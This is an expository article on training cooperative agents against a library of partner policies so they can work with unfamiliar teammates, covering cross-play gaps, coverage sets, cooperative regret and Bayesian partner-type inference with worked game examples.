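# Best-response training against a library of partners as a defence against unknown teammates

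## The problem of working with a partner one has never met

Best-response training against a library of partners prepares an artificial agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. A designer assembles a collection of simulated partners and trains the agent to do as well as it can with each of them, hoping that the skill carries over to partners outside the collection. The method belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error from rewards that depend on what they all do. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a diverse population of partners as a dominant approach to the problem.

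Suppose two players who cannot talk must each go to one of two landmarks, A or B. Each earns a point only if both end up at the same one. Two programs that train together will soon settle on one landmark, say A. A second pair, trained separately, may just as well settle on B. Each pair now scores a point every time and has nothing left to learn. But if the pairs swap one member, one player in each new team heads for A and the other for B. Both teams score zero, even though every player does what it was trained to do. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots on a collision course. Both can swerve left or both can swerve right, and separate training runs pick a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

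The *agent* is the program that must learn to work with teammates it has never met (many papers call it the "ego agent" or "learner"). The *partner* is the other player, whose behaviour the agent neither controls nor knows in advance. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. The *return* is the total reward the team collects over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, such as "meet at A", that works only if both players follow it. A *best response* to a partner is a policy that earns the highest expected return with that partner. If the partner always walks to A, the best response is to walk to A.

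Write $J(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected return when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the partner follows policy $\sigma$. If a designer runs the same training procedure $n$ times, run $i$ yields a pair $(\pi_i,\sigma_i)$. The *self-play return* is what a partner earns with the teammate it trained with, and the *cross-play return* is what players from different runs earn together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use averages that amount to

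$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}J(\pi_i,\sigma_i),\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\sigma_j).$$

A large gap between the self-play average $\overline{SP}$ and the cross-play average $\overline{XP}$ means that the players rely on conventions that players from other training runs don't share. For example, if one pair meets at A and the other meets at B, then $\overline{SP}=1$ and $\overline{XP}=0$.

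The gap can be nearly as bad in a serious game. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve models with what was then the best method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The models averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another.

Chess and poker programs have long trained by self-play without this trouble. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who departs from optimal play can only help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the program plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it plans for 8 because it assumes the human will pick the best branch, and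 it gets 1 when the human does not.

### The two-stage recipe

The first stage is to build a library of $K$ partner policies, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$. A designer can write them by hand, fit them to records of human play, or generate them by reinforcement learning; Fictitious Co-Play, for instance, stocks its library with copies saved at several points in separate training runs. The second stage is to train one agent to maximise its average return over partners drawn from the library. In the form that Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give for existing methods, the objective is

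$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\sigma_k),\qquad J(\pi,\sigma_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the policies open to the agent, and $\pi^{*}$ is one that does best. The factor $1/K$ weights every partner in the library equally. At step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the game, $a_t$ is the pair of actions the two players choose, and $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward they share. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the game and in both players' choices.

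Whether an agent trained to maximise its average score over a library of partners has to compromise between them depends on what it can observe. Suppose the library has two partners, one that always walks to A and one that always walks to B. An agent that commits to A from the start averages one half. An agent that watches the partner's first steps and then follows averages nearly 1, falling short only because of the delay. Because a policy takes the whole history as its input, a single policy can act as the best response to the first partner in one episode and to the second in the next. If both players must choose at once and only once, the agent has nothing to observe before it chooses and can average at most one half.

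The designer wants the agent to earn a high return with *held-out partners*, those used for testing and never for training, and the average return over the library is only a proxy for this. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, pose a nested problem in which the designer chooses the library so that the agent that is optimal for it also earns the highest average return over an unknown test set. Using the test set as the library would solve this trivially, but the designer does not have it. How well the agent does with held-out partners therefore depends on which partners are in the library, and in particular on whether training with them teaches the agent a *coverage set*, a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner.

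### Two traditions

Two lines of research study strangers who must cooperate. The older one is *ad hoc teamwork*. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models on the same kind of problem, traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues stated the problem formally in 2010, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They asked for an agent that can join teammates it does not know, on a task to which each of them can contribute. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. The passers-by all want to help, but they share no language and do not know who has a telephone or first-aid training. The machines they had in mind included rescue robots from different countries and old software that nobody can change any more.

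Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. An evaluator draws a task and a team that can do it, removes one member at random, and records the score with each candidate in the empty place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Stone and colleagues compared building such an agent to filling a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for working out which class the present teammates belong to. Library training follows this description almost literally.

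The other tradition, *zero-shot coordination*, began with Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper. They imagined several firms that build autonomous vehicles independently. The firms can agree on a learning algorithm but not on the strategies it produces, and their vehicles must work together the first time they meet. Hu and colleagues asked which algorithm the firms should agree on.

A game with ten levers shows how different the two questions can be. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine differ only in labels that the players do not share, so two strangers who both aim for a full point match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. If both see this and pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Other-Play, reaches this solution by training each player with a partner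 whose labels have been shuffled at random, so that conventions based on arbitrary labels no longer raise the score.

Best-response training leads to a different choice. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent trained against a population of ordinary self-play partners will pull one of the nine levers at random, because its partners never pull the tenth. This is the right choice with those partners, since the tenth lever would earn nothing, but the wrong one with a partner trained by Other-Play. Which policy is better therefore depends on who the stranger is likely to be.

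Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination differ mainly in what they assume about partners. Ad hoc teamwork takes partners as given, whatever their origin, while zero-shot coordination assumes that they have also prepared for strangers, by the same method. The two also differ in how agents adapt. An ad hoc agent typically learns about its partner during play, whereas zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update a policy after training, though a fixed policy can still react to what it has seen. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards, but this leaves out the disagreement over the levers. Library training belongs in principle with ad hoc teamwork, since it seeks a best response to a distribution of partners, but researchers in both traditions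 use it.

Researchers in the zero-shot tradition usually test an algorithm by pairing agents from repeated runs of one program, which differ only in their random starting points. Agents built by two firms would come from different programs. To check whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies with 22 variants of Other-Play and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Average cross-play scores were nearly the same within a variant (4.89) as between variants (4.85). This result supports the shortcut of using one program, but they had the computing budget for only one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and the shortcut remains untested elsewhere.

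### Competent partners in good faith

Nobody can cooperate well with every conceivable partner, since some make success impossible. Researchers therefore restrict which partners they consider. Stone and colleagues call a potential teammate competent if, for each task, some team that includes it reaches a minimum expected score. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues adapt this to policies and call a partner feasible if at least one policy earns more than a set threshold with it. Lowering the threshold admits less capable partners. A feasible partner need not be skilled or easy to interpret.

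Mirsky and colleagues list three premises of ad hoc teamwork: the players have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone pursues the common goal. The third is an assumption of good faith, separate from the other two. Teammates may also have private aims, such as a footballer's wish to earn a bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the shared task. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) keeps the same three premises.

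*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes research on strangers who may not share the agent's goal at all. An agent that meets such strangers also has to judge whom to trust and resist exploitation. Maximising a common return over a library of well-meaning partners gives it no practice in either, so the method addresses a teammate's unfamiliarity but not malice.

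### The test games

Most experiments use a handful of games. *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game, puts two cooks in a small kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 steps. Five kitchen layouts are standard:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
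- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a better position for different jobs.
- Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel around a narrow loop.
- Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

In *Level-Based Foraging*, players move around a grid and collect food items. Players and items have skill levels, which determine who must cooperate to collect what. In the two-player version that Rahman, Cui and Stone use, both players must stand next to the same item and choose to collect it at the same time, for 0.33 points each. The six conventions are the orders in which the players can collect the items.

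Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed *Hanabi*, a harder game, as a benchmark because players see everyone's cards except their own. Two to five players try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens on a hint, which points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players give them extra meaning purely by convention. In one mismatched pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero under the official rules, but many researchers, including Hu and colleagues, count the cards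 played up to that point, which makes some published scores hard to compare.

The corner-meeting games are the landmark problem on a grid with four corners. In *Cooperative Reaching*, both players earn 1 point when they arrive at the same corner together. *Weighted Cooperative Reaching* also pays for some mismatches:

| Agent's corner | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
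| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that has learned only to walk to A still collects 6 points with a partner who goes to C, while the best response would earn 8. The gap is small enough that someone reading the scores could easily miss that the agent has not learned the third convention.

### Scoring an agent against what was possible

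An agent's raw return depends on both how well it played and how high a score its partner made possible. Suppose an Overcooked agent earns 40 points with a slow partner and 100 with a quick one. If the best possible scores were 40 with the slow partner and 200 with the quick one, the agent played perfectly with the slow partner and poorly with the quick one, even though its raw score was higher with the quick one. Partners with whom high scores are possible also dominate a plain average of raw returns, so a total failure with a weak partner barely lowers it.

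The *normalised return* divides by what was possible:

$$\frac{J(\pi,\sigma)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)},$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ is a best response to partner $\sigma$. The slow partner now yields 1 and the quick one 0.5. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, adopts this measure and averages it over a fixed set of held-out partners. Normalising also helps across versions of a game, since the maximum return in the benchmark's Level-Based Foraging is 0.5, while a team that collects everything in Rahman, Cui and Stone's version earns about 1.

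The weak point of normalised return is its denominator, the return that a best response would earn with the partner. Nobody can compute an exact best response in games of this size, so experimenters usually substitute the highest return that any trained policy has achieved with that partner. The *JaxAHT* experiments show that reinforcement learning from scratch often falls short of the true best response. An estimate that is too low inflates the agent's score. If 200 points are possible but the best policy found earns 160, an agent that earns 120 gets a normalised return of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

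## Why a small library can cover partners it does not contain

Even on a five-by-five grid, two players have far more possible policies than anyone could simulate, so a library holds only a tiny sample of the partners an agent might meet. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue that a tiny sample can be enough, because many different partners call for the same response. For example, one partner may walk straight to corner A, another may take a longer route, and a third may stop twice on the way, but the agent should go to A with all three. If the designer groups every possible partner by best response, one library member per group may be enough. Training with that member teaches the agent a response that also works with partners in the group it has never met.

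In earlier work on the same idea, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues call two partners superficially different if a single policy is a best response to both. For example, if all the partners in a library go to landmark A but take different paths, an agent trained on it learns only to go to A, and it fails with a new partner who prefers landmark B. Training with just two partners, one for each landmark, would teach the agent to follow its partner.

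### Coverage sets and cooperative regret

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to the agent and $\Sigma$ the set of partners it might meet. A set of policies $C\subseteq\Pi$ is a *coverage set* if

$$\max_{\pi\in C}J(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,\sigma)\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma.$$

In words, for every possible partner, some policy in $C$ does as well with that partner as any policy could. Rahman, Cui and Stone require this after every history as well as at the start, so that $C$ still contains a best response partway through an episode.

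A coverage set remains one when it gains extra policies, so the set of all policies trivially qualifies. A *minimum coverage set* has no such padding. It is a coverage set that stops being one if it loses any member:

$$C\setminus\{\pi\}\ \text{is not a coverage set, for every }\pi\in C.$$

For each policy in this set, the library should contain a partner to which that policy is a best response.

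Despite its name, a minimum coverage set need not be the smallest possible coverage set. In the two-landmark example, suppose each partner always goes to A or always goes to B, and the players have plenty of time. The policies "go to A" and "go to B" form a minimum coverage set, since dropping either leaves one partner without a best response. But waiting and then following the partner is a best response to both, so that policy is a minimum coverage set on its own. Library training aims for a single policy of this kind, and the larger set shows which responses it must be able to produce.

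The idea of a coverage set comes from planning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) credits the term to work from 2003 on planning for several cooperating agents. In multi-objective planning, a planner may not know how a user will weigh competing goals, such as speed and cost, and so prepares a coverage set, which includes an optimal plan for every weighting. In cooperation with strangers, the unknown partner takes the place of the unknown weighting. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) warns that coverage sets are not unique and that building one as small as possible is "far from trivial".

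To measure what a missing response costs, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define *cooperative regret*, the return that a partner's best response would earn minus the return that the agent earns with that partner:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\sigma)=J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-J(\pi,\sigma).$$

Zero regret means that the agent did as well as any policy could have done with this partner. A coverage set is a set of policies that includes, for every partner, at least one with zero regret. The best return achievable with a partner does not depend on the agent's policy, so for a fixed mix of partners, the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret.

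### A worked example with four corners

Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the corner game that also pays for some mismatches, shows how the grouping works. Rahman, Cui and Stone hid the partner from the agent in their experiments, so within one episode a partner amounts to four probabilities, $p_A$ to $p_D$, of ending at each corner. The agent's expected reward for going to each corner is

$$\begin{aligned}r_A&=10p_A+6(p_C+p_D), & r_B&=10p_B+6(p_C+p_D),\\ r_C&=6(p_A+p_B)+8p_C, & r_D&=6(p_A+p_B)+8p_D.\end{aligned}$$

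The minimum coverage set has four members, one for each corner. A library of four partners, each always going to a different corner, has one member from every group. The table gives the agent's expected reward with two of these partners and with five partners outside the library.

| Partner's behaviour | Agent goes to A | Agent goes to B | Agent goes to C | Agent goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
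| Always A | **10** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always C | 6 | 6 | **8** | 0 |
| A 55%, others 15% each | **7.3** | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| C 55%, others 15% each | 5.7 | 5.7 | **6.2** | 3.0 |
| All four equally often | **5.5** | **5.5** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A or B equally often | 5.0 | 5.0 | **6.0** | **6.0** |
| C or D equally often | **6.0** | **6.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The partner that goes to A 55% of the time was one of fifteen held-out partners in the experiments. No partner in the library behaves this way, since the library's A partner always goes to A. Going to A is still the best response, with an expected reward of $5.5+0.9+0.9=7.3$, and the agent already learned this response from the library's A partner.

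If the library lacks the C and D partners, the agent knows how to meet only at A and B. Its regret is 2 with a partner heading for C (it scores 6 instead of 8), but just 0.5 with the partner that goes to C only 55% of the time. Two points is the most it can lose with any partner, provided it picks the better of its two responses. In plain Cooperative Reaching, a mismatch scores nothing, so an agent with the same library would score nothing with a partner heading for C. How much the agent loses when a group is missing therefore depends heavily on how many points the game gives for a mismatch.

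Maximising average return over partners can also lead the agent to choose an action that is not the best response to any of them. Suppose the agent trains with two partners it cannot tell apart, one that always goes to A and one that always goes to B. Going to A or to B earns $(10+0)/2=5$ on average, while going to C earns 6 with either partner. The agent will therefore go to C (or D, which is just as good), although the best response to each partner would earn 10.

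These rewards match those for a single partner that tosses a coin between A and B, but the best strategy differs once the players meet repeatedly. With a partner that always goes to the same corner, the agent can try A first and switch to B if it gets nothing. Over ten episodes this earns 95 points on average, against 60 for always going to C. With the coin-tossing partner, past episodes don't help predict the next toss, so the agent can earn at most 6 points per episode on average. Rahman, Cui and Stone trained their agents with a method that carries memory over from one episode to the next, because the reward at the end of an episode was the only clue to which partner the agent had.

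### How many groups there are

The argument supports a small library only if there are few groups. A game with finitely many states and actions always has a finite coverage set. If the partner's policy is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem, which always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. The set of all non-random policies is therefore a coverage set, but it can be enormous. On a five-by-five grid, the two players can occupy 625 pairs of positions, and with five actions available in each, there are $5^{625}$ such policies, or about $10^{437}$.

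Most of these policies are presumably unnecessary. A policy can be removed if there is no partner with whom it does at least as well as every other policy in the set. Rahman, Cui and Stone describe this test but note that there can be too many candidates to check.

Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) computed complete coverage sets for a restricted class of problems. The corner game can illustrate their method if we include only partners that go to A with probability $p$ and otherwise to B. Going to A earns $10p$, going to B earns $10(1-p)$, and going to C earns 6. The search starts at the two ends, where the best responses are B (at $p=0$) and A (at $p=1$). The lines for A and B cross at $p=0.5$, and solving the problem there gives a better response, C. The line for C crosses B's at $p=0.4$ and A's at $p=0.6$. No response does better at either point, so the search is complete. B is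 best up to 0.4, C from 0.4 to 0.6, and A above 0.6, with D tied with C throughout.

The search can skip all the points in between because of a theorem that Becker and colleagues prove. If one policy is a best response at two points, it is a best response everywhere on the line between them. Suppose a partner behaves like $\sigma_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise like $\sigma_2$, choosing at the start of the episode. The agent's expected return is

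$$\alpha J(\pi,\sigma_1)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi,\sigma_2),$$

and a policy that maximises both terms also maximises their sum. So any mixture of partners from the same group belongs to that group too. This gives some reason to expect broad groups. It offers no such assurance about mixtures of partners from different groups, as the coin-tossing partner shows.

Becker and colleagues' test problems were less encouraging. In them, two Mars rovers each pass five sites in a fixed order. At each site a rover either collects data, which takes an uncertain amount of time, or skips ahead, and the day is too short to collect everything. Some sites lie on both routes, and data from a shared site is worth only one and a half times as much if both rovers collect it. A rover's best plan therefore depends on how likely the other is to collect at each shared site.

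Across 200 random problems, the coverage set averaged 59 policies with two shared sites, 217 with three and 230 with four. The last two averages are too low because Becker and colleagues skipped any problem with more than 600 policies in its coverage set, which excluded 21% of the problems with three shared sites and 24% of those with four. Each rover faced only 50 situations with two choices in each, so it had about $10^{15}$ possible policies. A few hundred is a tiny fraction of that, but far more than the three to eight partners in the libraries that Rahman and his co-authors generated. In Overcooked, where partners can get in each other's way at almost any step, there are probably many more groups.

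A minimum coverage set may be larger than a designer needs, though. Two policies can both belong to the set even if their returns differ only slightly, and a designer who accepts a little regret can do without one of them. In the corner game, two of the four responses are enough to stay within 2 points of the best possible reward with every partner. It is unclear how much the rover sets would shrink under a similar allowance.

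There is also some evidence that larger libraries help in practice. In the *PopGen* (2026) experiments, agents trained with larger populations earned more with their worst held-out partner. This could be because small libraries miss groups, but the larger libraries were also more varied, which could explain the result instead.

### Whether the library reaches every group

A library with as many partners as there are groups may still miss some of the groups. Rahman, Cui and Stone tested this in Level-Based Foraging, where they count one group for each of the six collection orders. They set their library-building algorithm, L-BRDiv, to produce exactly six partners. In three of four runs the library led to five of the six responses, and in the other it led to four. The competing methods found fewer. If strangers used all six orders equally often, an agent trained on the better libraries would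 still lack the right response for one stranger in six.

Six may also be an undercount. Two of the eight held-out partners in that experiment choose items by distance. One always goes for the nearest item and the other for the furthest, so their order changes with the layout. A fixed order is unlikely to be the best response to either partner on every board. The agent would need a rule that takes the layout into account, and training with six partners that each follow a different fixed order would do little to teach it one.

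The choice of representative matters too. The partner that tosses a coin between A and B belongs to the group for which C is a best response. But D is just as good with this partner, so an agent trained with it may learn D and never learn C. A partner that always goes to C is a better representative, because C is the only best response to it.

### Whether the agent can tell in time

Even a library that reaches every group can leave the agent with regret. Wang and colleagues describe a one-step task in which two players each take one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they take different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The complete coverage set therefore has two members, "take the second" and "take the first", but the agent has to choose before seeing what its partner does. If success is worth 1 point and the agent takes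 the first object with probability $q$, its regret is $q$ with the first partner and $1-q$ with the second. The two regrets add up to 1, so no policy has zero regret with both. Tossing a fair coin gives the best guarantee, a regret of one half with either partner.

A policy with zero regret for every partner would form a coverage set by itself, as waiting and following does in the landmark game. The object game has no such policy, and adding more or better partners to the library would not create one. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret instead.

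Training may fail to teach the agent to learn about its partner even when it has time to do so. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that an agent trained with a whole population at once often ends up with one fixed, all-purpose policy, much like the agent that always goes to C. It proposes clustering partners by behaviour and training a specialist for each cluster. However, partners can behave very differently and still have the same best response, so these clusters may not match the groups that share a best response.

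An agent can also lose reward while it identifies its partner. In the weighted corner game, suppose the partner always goes to the same corner and the agent starts by going to A. A reward of 10 means the partner is at A, and a reward of 0 means it is at B. A reward of 6 means it is at C or D, and going to C in the next episode shows which. The agent knows its partner after two episodes at most. It loses no points in the search if the partner is at A, 2 if it is at C, and 10 if it is at B or D. This loss hardly matters over a hundred episodes but matters a great deal over two or three. A partner that sometimes changes corners takes longer to identify.

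With some partners the damage is permanent. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which two players repeat the following game indefinitely:

| Agent's action | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 until the agent plays 2, then switches to 3 for good. The other plays 2 until the agent plays 1, then also switches to 3 for good. Each partner has a simple best response that earns 2 points every round. But the agent must make its first move before it knows anything about its partner, and that move either matches the partner or locks the team into 1 point per round. Choosing the first move by a coin toss and sticking with it earns 1.5 points per round on average with each partner, and no policy can guarantee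 more than that with both. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but note that a partner might well retreat to a safe action after a teammate does something unexpected.

Forgiving partners can defeat a learner too. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee the long-run average of the best fixed action with every partner, even if the partner never holds early mistakes against the agent. The proof uses a game with $N$ actions that pays 1 when the players match and 0 otherwise. The partner plays at random at first and starts to match the agent only later. An algorithm that eventually settles on one action may settle on the wrong one before the partner gives anything away. An algorithm that never stops experimenting has the opposite weakness, because the partner can wait to match an action until the agent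 is about to abandon it. For some partner, the agent's shortfall comes to at least

$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions this is close to 0.32 points per round out of a possible 1.

This is a worst case, since each partner in the proof is designed to make one particular algorithm fail. But ordinary learners cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the partner always plays the best response to the frequencies of the agent's past actions. In the game in the table, after a thousand rounds of action 1, the agent would have to play action 2 for more than a thousand rounds before the partner followed. An agent that tried action 2 for only a hundred rounds would wrongly conclude that action 2 is never worth playing.

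Wang and colleagues avoid both difficulties by assuming that a partner's choices depend only on the current state of the game. Such a partner cannot retaliate for what happened in earlier rounds, or learn from it, unless the state records it. The assumption makes it safer for the agent to experiment, but it fits human partners poorly, since people remember what a teammate did and change how they play.

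## How the agent recognises its partner and chooses a response

An agent that has learned several responses must still work out which one suits its current partner. A designer can program the agent to keep a probability for each candidate partner. Alternatively, the designer can train a network with memory on the whole library, so that it learns how to tell partners apart.

### A probability for each type

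In the explicit approach, each candidate is a *type*, a hypothesis about the partner's complete policy. Types can be library members, hand-written rules or models fitted to records of play, as long as each one gives a probability for every action the partner might take next. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call their version Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2013). The name refers to John Harsanyi, who introduced types to game theory in 1967, and Richard Bellman, whose equation is the standard rule for planning ahead.

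Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, $b_\tau$ the partner's action at step $\tau$, and $\sigma_\theta(b\mid h)$ the probability that type $\theta$ gives to action $b$ after history $h$. The agent starts with a prior probability $P(\theta)$ for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\theta\mid h_t)=\frac{P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\sigma_\theta(b_\tau\mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\sigma_{\theta'}(b_\tau\mid h_\tau)}.$$

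The numerator is the type's prior probability times the probability that a partner of that type would have done everything the partner did. Suppose type 1 steps left with probability 0.8, type 2 steps left with probability 0.2, and the agent starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. After three left steps, the numerators are $0.5\times0.8^3=0.256$ for type 1 and $0.5\times0.2^3=0.004$ for type 2. Dividing the first by their sum gives type 1 a probability of $0.256/0.260$, or about 98.5%.

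The agent then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected return $E(a\mid h)$, given by

$$\begin{aligned}E(a\mid h)&=\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta\mid h)\sum_b\sigma_\theta(b\mid h)\,Q(h,a,b),\\ Q(h,a,b)&=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\Big[R(s,a,b)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(a'\mid h,a,b,s')\Big].\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. The first line averages over what the partner might do, weighting each type by its probability. The second adds the immediate reward to the best return the agent expects from the next step on.

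These formulas come from *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), the later statement of the method. The original keeps the type probabilities fixed during planning, whereas the later version also updates them along each imagined future, so the agent can value an action for what it would reveal. In the weighted corner game with a hidden partner who always goes to A or always goes to B, an agent that plans with fixed probabilities goes to C in every episode. Because C gives the same reward with both partners, the agent never finds out which one it has. An agent using the later version tries A first and learns from the reward which partner it has.

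This kind of planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Designers therefore limit the depth or sample only some of the futures. PLASTIC-Policy, which Barrett, Rosenfeld, Kraus and Stone describe in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2017), avoids planning during play. For each team it has met before, it stores a model of how the team behaves and a policy trained as a response to it. With new teammates, it updates the probability that they match each stored team and follows the policy for the most likely one.

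This method adds an explicit selector to library training. It takes little compute, but the agent can only choose among the responses it has stored. If it has stored only "go to A" and "go to B", it cannot hedge by going to C, as HBA would if it had a single episode to play and did not know which partner it had.

### When the right type is among the candidates

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its partner's future actions eventually become accurate if the partner's true type is among the candidates, every candidate starts with a probability above zero, and the partner keeps the same type throughout. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer from repeated games to games with changing states.

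An agent can predict its partner accurately without identifying the partner's type. In one of their examples, two types both play C whenever the agent has just played C. After any other move, one type switches to D for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that keeps playing C predicts its partner perfectly but learns nothing about which type it is. If the agent provokes the switch, the types behave identically from then on, so it can learn nothing more about the type. The theorem therefore covers the play that actually happens, and the agent may still be wrong about what its partner would have done if the agent had acted differently.

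The starting probabilities, or prior, can also have lasting effects. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated two-player, two-action games. HBA always had ten candidates, one of them correct, and often found the right one within three to five rounds, but different priors still led to different average payoffs long afterwards. The prior affects the agent's first moves, an adaptive partner responds to them, and play can settle into a better or worse pattern before the agent knows whom it is playing with. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it. In 57 of the 78 games the players disagreed about the best outcome, so the effect may well be smaller when they share a reward.

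Bayes' rule can eliminate every candidate type if the partner changes type during play. Suppose one type always chooses A, the other always chooses B, and the partner switches between them. Seeing A permanently rules out the type that always chooses B, and seeing B rules out the other. PLASTIC-Policy uses a softer update that multiplies each type's weight by $1-\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the partner's action under that type and $\eta$ is a small constant, so a single unexpected action cannot eliminate a type.

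Another remedy is to add the probabilities that each type assigns to the partner's actions instead of multiplying them. Albrecht and colleagues show that this recovers how often the partner uses each type, provided that the types eventually stop overlapping and stop acting at random. Otherwise it can fail even in simple cases. If the partner always plays A and the candidate types are "always A" and "A or B with equal chance", multiplying soon makes the agent nearly certain of the first type, while adding keeps that type's probability at two thirds however long the game lasts.

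Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also gave recent actions more weight in the sum. They tested this in Level-Based Foraging with a partner that switched rules every 10 to 20 steps. The agent collected as much per step as a version that was always told the current rule.

### When every type is wrong

A partner from outside the library will usually match none of the types exactly. The probabilities the agent assigns to the types still have to add up to 1, so the agent can become almost certain that the partner is one of them when it is not.

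The left-right example shows how. Suppose the partner really steps left half the time, while the agent still considers only the 80% type and the 20% type. Let $d$ be the number of left steps minus the number of right steps. The logarithm of the odds on type 1 is

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{type 1})}{\Pr(\text{type 2})}=d\,\ln 4 ,$$

which moves up or down by about 1.39 at every step with equal chance. This is a random walk. On average it takes only nine steps for $d$ to reach 3 or $-3$, at which point the agent gives one of the wrong types a probability of 98.5%. After 100 steps there is about a 76% chance that the agent is at least 99.6% sure of one of them. More evidence makes matters worse, because the walk tends to wander further from zero as time passes. It also returns to zero now and then, so the agent may switch from near-certainty in one wrong type to near-certainty in the other.

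If the partner stepped left 60% of the time, the walk would drift upwards and the agent would settle on type 1. In general, Bayes' rule favours the type that predicts the partner best on average, but the best response to that type may not suit the partner well.

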